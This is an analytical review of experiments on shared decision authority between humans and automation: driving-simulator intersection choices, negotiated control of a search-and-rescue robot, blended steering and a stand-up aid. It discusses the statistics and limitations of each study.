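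Drivers notice wrong advice more easily than correct advice. A driver who follows the arrow and gets stuck behind a bus sees that it was wrong, but one who avoids a queue by following it never sees the queue, and may remember only that the detour looked unnecessary. This could make drivers more sceptical of the arrow than its accuracy warrants. The car could report afterwards how long the other road would have taken, but the driver would have to trust the automation's estimate of that too.

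An explanation may still be more useful at an intersection than it was in these experiments. With the reviews and the skin images, the explanation pointed to words or areas that people could already see. A message that there is a queue two blocks to the right would give the driver new information, though it would take longer to read than an arrow.

In-Mind proposes simpler displays that show low, medium or high confidence instead of a percentage, and systems that state what they are good and bad at. A car might tell the driver that it is reliable on distant queues but often misses vehicles that have just stopped. This would suit the intersection well, because the driver would know when to rely on their own view. The article offers these as design ideas and does not test them. It also suggests letting a system make the decision itself when it is very confident and its user is known to struggle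 with similar cases. In a car, the automation would then lead in those cases, so this would no longer be a way to improve human lead.

Better displays also cannot help if drivers understand the advice but do not want to follow it. Picco, Stuiver and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Information, assessment, or decision* with 29 people in a driving simulator. On different drives, the display showed their speed and distance to the car ahead as numbers, a thumbs up or down for each, or an instruction such as "slow down". The feedback had little effect overall. Direct instructions improved driving the most, but participants liked them less. Picco and colleagues recommend that future measures try to change how drivers see the risks or give them an outside incentive.

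## Experiments comparing leader-follower designs with joint decisions

An automated system that can only recommend a road has no effect on the trip if the driver ignores it. A system with equal authority can maintain its choice for a while or switch to the driver's. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether equal authority leads to better decisions, once with a simulated car and once with a simulated robot.

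### The driving experiment

Rothfuß describes the driving experiment in his thesis. The journal version, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* (Rothfuß, Wörner and colleagues, 2023), presents it as a first experimental evaluation of human-machine cooperation at the decision level.

Each participant sat in a driving simulator and crossed a 12-by-8 grid of intersections from one corner to the opposite corner. At each intersection, the driver and the automation had to choose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. They aimed to reach the destination as quickly as possible. A map showed the car's position and the destination but no traffic.

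Driving from one intersection to the next took 14.5 seconds on a clear road. A vehicle in the way added one to eight delay steps of 3.6 seconds each, with cars adding the fewest and trucks the most. The fastest route passed 17 intersections and included 29 delay steps, so even a perfect trip took about six minutes.

Rothfuß gave the driver correct information about the next intersection only, and the automation correct information about all later ones. At some intersections, the automation had false information about the traffic right in front of the car, which imitated sensors that need time to register a change.

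He then placed the traffic to control which road each partner preferred and how strongly. At a "conflict" intersection, the partners preferred different roads, and each expected to lose at least three delay steps by taking their second choice. At a "persuasion" intersection, one partner had a similarly strong preference, but the other expected to lose only one step by taking their second choice. At a "trivial" intersection, both preferred the same road.

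| Type of intersection | In the whole grid | With false information | On the fastest route | With false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 29 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 33 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Trivial | 30 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 21 | 17 | 6 |

The total leaves out the grid's four corners. At the 71 intersections without false information, the automation's first choice should have been the fastest road. The driver could therefore improve on the automation's choice only at the other 21, but these made up a larger share of the fastest route than of the whole grid.

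A persuasion intersection shows how concessions can help. Suppose the left road looks clear to the driver and a car blocks the road straight ahead, but the automation knows that a truck blocks the left road farther on. Turning left delays the driver by eight steps in total, and going straight by one. A driver who leads and ignores the automation turns left and loses seven more steps than by going straight. If the automation can insist, the driver has little reason to hold out, because giving way appears to add only one step.

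Conflict intersections, where both partners have strong preferences, are harder. The automation had correct information at 15 of them and false information at 14. The strength of the automation's preference could not show the driver whether its information was correct, so the driver had to look at the road it preferred and judge whether it had missed a vehicle there.

### The four designs

After a three-second countdown, the driver touched an arrow for their preferred road, and the automation immediately displayed its own preference. Either partner could then propose another road at any time. They had nine seconds to agree before the car entered the intersection, and a shrinking bar showed the time left.

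Rothfuß compared two leader-follower designs with two of his own that give the human and the machine equal authority. One of his designs uses negotiation theory, and the automation lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. The other uses a war of attrition, a game in which each side waits for the other to give up.

| Design | Automation's response to a disagreement | Choice that counts at the deadline |
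|---|---|---|
| Human lead | Accepts the driver's choice without resistance | The driver's |
| Automation lead | Keeps its own choice | The automation's |
| Negotiation | Insists at first and later makes concessions | The driver's |
| War of attrition | Waits for the driver to give way, but may concede first | The automation's |

The 33 participants, 27 men and 6 women, were between 22 and 57 years old, with an average age of 29. All had a driving licence, and about a third had used a driving simulator before. They first practised on a smaller grid and then completed one trip with each design. Participants were told that the automation had information about later delays but could be wrong about nearby ones. They were not told which design was active.

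All four trips used the same grid, but Rothfuß rotated the map each time so that drivers would not recognise it. He also varied the order of the designs between drivers, so practice should not have favoured any one design.

After each decision, the screen showed how much longer the chosen road had taken than the best one, along with the running total of this lost time for the trip. Drivers therefore learned quickly whether their choices were good, which participants in most studies of AI advice never find out.

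### Did the leading driver see the automation's choice?

If the automation displayed nothing when the human led, the experiment compared joint decisions with those of a driver who had no access to the automation's information. If it displayed its choice, the comparison was with a simple form of decision support.

The human-lead design seems to have included decision support, because Rothfuß describes the display of the automation's preference as part of every decision, and the screen had a separate colour for it. But in his description of human lead he says only that the automation "might have proposed" a road before accepting the driver's choice. His appendix on the automation's settings covers the negotiation and war-of-attrition designs and doesn't settle whether drivers saw the automation's preference under human lead.

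When drivers saw the automation's preference, they saw only an arrow, without travel times or reasons. The arrow appeared only after they had made their own first choice. Rothfuß had drivers choose first because participants in an earlier study had sometimes waited until just before the deadline to act. He notes that it may be better for the automation to propose first in other applications.

The experiment did not include more informative decision support, such as a display of the later delay on each road. Rothfuß left out decision support as a separate design because he thought the intersections were too clear for it to help. This reason is unconvincing, since a display could have shown the driver what lay beyond the next intersection, which the driver could not see. He also left out designs in which the lead shifts, because the decisions were short and the automation's information was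 sometimes wrong.

### Travel time

Rothfuß measured how many delay steps each trip took beyond the fastest possible trip. Drivers lost less time with either equal-authority design than with either leader-follower design. He plots the results without stating the averages, so the average time saved per trip is not available in seconds.

The test statistics still give an idea of how consistent the difference was. Rothfuß used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the trips from best to worst and checks whether the average ranks of the groups differ by more than chance would explain. For two groups of equal size, and leaving aside ties, its statistic is

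H = 3D² / (N + 1)

where N is the total number of trips and D is the difference between the two average ranks. With 33 drivers and four trips each, N is 132. Rothfuß reports an H of 72.1 for the comparison between the two leader-follower designs and the two equal-authority designs. Any value above 3.84 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

An H of 72.1 gives a D of about 56.5. If every trip with equal authority had been faster than every leader-follower trip, D would have been 66. The probability that a randomly chosen trip with equal authority was faster than a randomly chosen leader-follower trip is ½ + D/N, or about 93 per cent.

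These figures contain an error. Rothfuß obtained an H of 64.8 when he compared the four designs separately. But splitting the same trips into smaller groups can only increase H or leave it unchanged, so the two values of H cannot both be correct for the same data. If 64.8 is correct, the probability is at most about 91 per cent. Both values are far above the threshold for significance, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which is correct.

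The Kruskal-Wallis test also assumes that the groups are independent, but here the same drivers appear in every group. A test for repeated measurements would have been more suitable. Ignoring the repetition usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

In pairwise comparisons, each equal-authority design was significantly faster than each leader-follower design. The difference between human lead and automation lead was much less certain (p = 0.042). Rothfuß counts it as significant in his results but not in his discussion, where he uses the lack of significance to argue that he had not made the automation-led design unreasonably weak.

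The joint designs therefore did better than the designs in which either partner led. This is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The driving task differed from most of the tasks in their analysis because each partner had information that the other lacked, and drivers could see the result of each choice.

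Rothfuß found no significant difference between the negotiation and war-of-attrition designs on any measure, although they had opposite rules for the deadline. Under negotiation, a driver who held out for nine seconds always got their way, so drivers had the final say, as they did under human lead. If drivers saw the automation's arrow in both of these designs, negotiation did better because the automation resisted for a while and could propose its second choice.

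The resistance may have given drivers useful information about how much was at stake, or it may simply have pressured them to follow an automation that was right at most intersections. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Rothfuß does not report how often the partners agreed before the deadline or which of them gave in.

### Drivers' ratings

After each trip, drivers rated the cooperation on scales from one to five. The table compares the leader-follower designs with the equal-authority designs. The share of variation, H divided by N − 1, is the proportion of the variation in the ranks that lies between the two pairs of designs. The rest comes from differences between drivers and other causes.

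| Measure | H | Share of variation | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra travel time | 72.1 | 55% | Equal authority |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 64% | Equal authority |
| Trust | 52.5 | 40% | Equal authority |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 18% | Equal authority |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 6% | Leader-follower |

Drivers found the equal-authority designs much more satisfying and somewhat more intuitive. In their comments, they called the leading automation "too dominant" and complained that it did not respond to suggestions. They criticised the following automation for "taking no responsibility". They noticed a willingness to compromise in the equal-authority designs.

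Rothfuß measured trust by asking how reliable the partner's cooperation was. This covers only part of what people usually mean by trust, because a driver can find an automation reliable in a simulator without being willing to trust it with a real trip.

Drivers rated the automation's behaviour as significantly more transparent, or clearer to them, under human lead than under negotiation (p = 0.016) or the war of attrition (p = 0.026). Rothfuß also writes that human lead was significantly more transparent than automation lead, but his table gives a p-value of 0.304 for that comparison. Automation lead was no more transparent than the equal-authority designs, so giving one partner all the authority was not enough to make the automation easier to understand.

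Rothfuß concludes that people prefer equal authority on the decision level. But the drivers could see their score during the trip, and their satisfaction closely followed it, with an average correlation of −0.81 between extra travel time and satisfaction. Drivers may have liked the equal-authority designs because they scored better with them, and might have been just as satisfied with a human-led design that produced equally fast trips. An experiment that hid the score, or matched the designs for travel time, could test this.

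The questionnaire also asked how strenuous each trip was. Rothfuß reports that some drivers called the leader-follower trips strenuous, but he doesn't report the ratings, so his results don't show whether repeated negotiation tired drivers more than simply choosing a road.

### How far the result applies

The experiment shows that joint decisions can save time when each partner knows something important that the other does not, but it didn't measure how often this happens on real roads. Rothfuß placed the traffic so that the partners' preferences would clash, and they did at 14 of the 17 intersections on the fastest route. On an ordinary commute, the driver and the car might agree at almost every intersection, and letting the driver lead would then add little travel time.

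Drivers also had an unusually simple job, because they did not have to steer and could spend about 12 of the 14.5 seconds between intersections on the next choice. In a real car, someone supervising the automation also has to watch for hazards. Negotiating every few seconds could keep their attention on the traffic, as Rothfuß hopes, or draw it to the touchscreen.

The worst result of a bad choice was a slower trip, so the experiment provides no evidence about decisions in which only one partner has seen a hazard. Nine seconds of negotiation could be harmful if a cyclist were in the way.

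The researchers who invented the equal-authority designs also built the leader-follower designs, chose the traffic and ran the test. The war of attrition design had an advantage that it would not have on a real road, because Rothfuß calculated how much was typically at stake for the automation from all the intersections in the test grid. In a city, the automation would have to estimate this from other trips, and a poor estimate might make it insist too much or too little.

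These limitations restrict what one can infer from the measured difference, but they do not make the difference itself doubtful. In the journal article, Rothfuß, Wörner and colleagues write only that it "may be beneficial" to design machines as equal partners, whereas the thesis claims that the experiment clearly reveals a human preference for equal authority.

### Negotiating who controls a robot

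The second Karlsruhe experiment dealt with a remotely operated robot that can drive itself or follow an operator's joypad. In *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) proposed that the operator and the robot's software negotiate which mode to use.

They built on existing software that switches between the modes when the robot seems to be doing badly. This switcher compares the robot's movement with the movement a route planner predicts. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the switcher changes the mode, sounds an alarm and announces the change. The operator can change the mode back at any time.

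Conflicts arise when the operator leaves the planned route for a good reason. For example, if the operator spots an injured person and steers towards them, the switcher treats the detour as a mistake and returns control to the robot's autonomous mode, which turns the robot away. The operator then takes control again, and the cycle repeats.

In the original switcher, the operator and the software have the same right to change the mode, so it is not a leader-follower design. The experiment therefore compared two forms of equal authority, one without negotiation and one with it. It provides evidence that negotiation is useful, but doesn't measure the drawbacks of having either the human or the automation lead.

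Its developers had already seen this weakness. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), they suggested replacing the "aggressive override" with negotiation, so that an operator could refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre. Two of them, Chiou and Stolkin, later worked with Rothfuß on the negotiating version, so the comparison is less likely to have used a poor copy of the original.

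With the negotiating version, a partner who wants to change the mode has to propose the change. A display shows both partners' choices and up to four seconds of negotiating time. The software scores each mode from 0 to 1. The mode in use scores 1 − g, where g is the robot's deviation from the plan on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other mode always scores 0.8. If d is the difference between the two scores, the software gives way after

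t = 4d^ε seconds

where ε is a setting that determines how readily it concedes. For example, if g is 0.6, the mode in use scores 0.4 and d is 0.4. With ε set to 1, the software holds out for 1.6 seconds.

Because d can never exceed 0.8, the software always gives way before the four seconds are over. An operator who persists therefore gets the mode they want, as in the negotiation design for the car. The software can only delay the operator's decision and draw attention to a possible mistake.

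Ten experienced robot operators tried both versions in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. They had to drive the robot to a destination quickly and without collisions. On the way, they left the planned route twice to inspect victims and nearby objects. The robot could not detect some obstacles there, but the operator could see them through its camera. In other areas, the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors or gave the operator sums to solve, so one partner had a reason to hand over control.

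| Measure | Original switcher | With negotiation | Operators with a better result under negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 238.4 s | 231.4 s | 6 better, 3 worse, 1 equal |
| Collisions per mission | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7 better, 0 worse, 3 equal |
| Workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 | 8 better, 2 worse |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire where a higher score means a more demanding task. Rothfuß's thesis reports only descriptive statistics because the group was small, but it lists each operator's results, which allow a simple check.

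All seven operators whose collision counts differed had fewer collisions with negotiation. If negotiation made no difference, all seven would change in the same direction only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the reduction in collisions is statistically significant on this test. The same test gives 11 per cent for workload and 51 per cent for completion time, so those differences could be due to chance.

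The timing of the collisions also supports Rothfuß's explanation. With the original switcher, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during a struggle for control, whereas with negotiation, only 1 of 8 happened while the partners were negotiating. Operators struggling for control could not concentrate on obstacles, and the robot was making movements they had not chosen.

Operators still disagreed with the software when they could negotiate with it. The ten operators had 87 conflicts with the original switcher and 71 negotiations with the new one. Many of the negotiations arose because the software still had no information about why the operator had left the route. Some operators said they wanted the robot to understand what they were looking for, so that they would not have to defend the same choice repeatedly.

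Eight of the ten participants found the original switcher more intrusive, but they disagreed about which version was more intuitive. At least four asked for more direct control over the negotiation, for example by getting the controls immediately when they wanted them. This request is hard to reconcile with the claim that people prefer equal authority, because it would put the human back in the lead at those moments.

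Another redesign of the same switcher used information about the operator's state and intentions and ranked situations by how critical they were. In a simulated disaster response in 2022, it led to significantly fewer collisions and conflicts than the original switcher. This suggests that negotiation is not the only remedy, and that it may be unnecessary if the robot can work out why the operator has left the route.

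### Shared steering without a human driver

*Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* (Provan and Sohége, 2018) compared a leader-follower arrangement with blended steering, at the level of vehicle control rather than decisions. The study simulated a car that changes lanes twice while avoiding obstacles. A second steering program with different priorities took the place of the human driver.

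The leader-follower arrangement was based on a Stackelberg game, in which the leader acts first and the follower responds. The simulated human and the automation took turns steering for one second each, starting with the human. This differs from human lead on the decision level because neither side could stop the other from taking its turn.

In blended steering, the car received a weighted average of both inputs throughout. Provan and Sohége tried two versions. One gave the human most of the weight and increased the automation's share as the car drifted from its planned path. With a tracking error of 0.2, for example, the human's input counted for 80 per cent and the automation's for 20. The other version reversed the weights, so the automation dominated. A third arrangement gave the human full control unless software with perfect knowledge of the path and obstacles predicted a problem.

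The researchers then made the simulated human drive worse. In one test it gave no input, as if the driver had fallen asleep. Human-dominated blending and the switching arrangement did badly because the automation gained influence only after the car had begun to leave its path. The leader-follower arrangement was only slightly affected because the automation still had control every other second.

In another test, the human steered towards an obstacle. All four arrangements avoided a collision. The leader-follower car stayed close to its planned path, but its direction fluctuated as the two programs alternated. Automation-dominated blending gave the smoothest and most accurate steering.

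Automation-dominated blending also coped best with most delays of up to two seconds, but every arrangement performed terribly when the final steering signal was delayed by half a second. When the researchers added a one-second disturbance to the dominant partner's input, automation-dominated blending again did best, but only narrowly. The leader-follower car swerved widely but still had a fairly low total error, because each program could steer accurately when it had full control.

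Provan and Sohége conclude that the automation should have primary control of the steering if it is accurate. That condition is important because they tested what happened when the human fell asleep, steered badly or reacted late, but did not give the human knowledge that the automation lacked. Automation-dominated blending did well because it reduced the influence of the human, who was the weaker partner in these tests.

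This is compatible with the Karlsruhe result, where each partner was sometimes the better informed. It also shows that "joint" control includes more than one alternative to the leader-follower model. Human-dominated blending did worse than taking turns in some tests, while automation-dominated blending did better. In both blends, a formula combined the inputs whether or not the partners wanted the same thing, so neither involved an agreement.

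### Replications and follow-ups

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the driving experiment in another simulator or a real car. The closest follow-up comes from the same institute in Karlsruhe and concerns the path of a movement, one level below the choice of manoeuvre. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* notes that earlier work had already let a person and an automated system negotiate a path by tit-for-tat, with each side answering the other's concessions with its own.

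Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, applied negotiation to a robotic arm that helps people get out of bed. The person holds a handle on the arm, which has a planned path. If the person pushes in another direction, the software estimates how stubborn they are from the strength and duration of the push, and from how far the movement differs from what they seem to want. The more stubborn the person, the further the robot departs from its own plan.

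The researchers compared this with an existing method in which a push bends the robot's planned path directly. They simulated a person whose preferred path gradually moved 13 centimetres away from the robot's. The simulated person insisted on this path for the first 40 seconds and then stopped pushing.

With negotiation, the robot came close to the person's preferred path before the pushing stopped. With the older method, the robot covered only about half the distance on average and swung back and forth. Effort, measured by adding up the force over time, was 15.6 newton-seconds with negotiation, more than 40 per cent lower than the 27.2 and 28.9 recorded for two settings of the older method.

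The size of the saving depends on how the researchers modelled the person. Their simulated person pushed in proportion to the distance from the preferred path, so a robot that moved closer automatically reduced the effort. They acknowledge that the swinging also came from this assumption, and that experiments are needed to find out how real people would push. The older method was not strictly a leader-follower design, because the person could partly change the robot's path.

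Schneider and colleagues still consider equal authority well suited to agreeing on a path. They expect that one partner will need the final authority when safety or time is critical, but the driving experiment did not test this.
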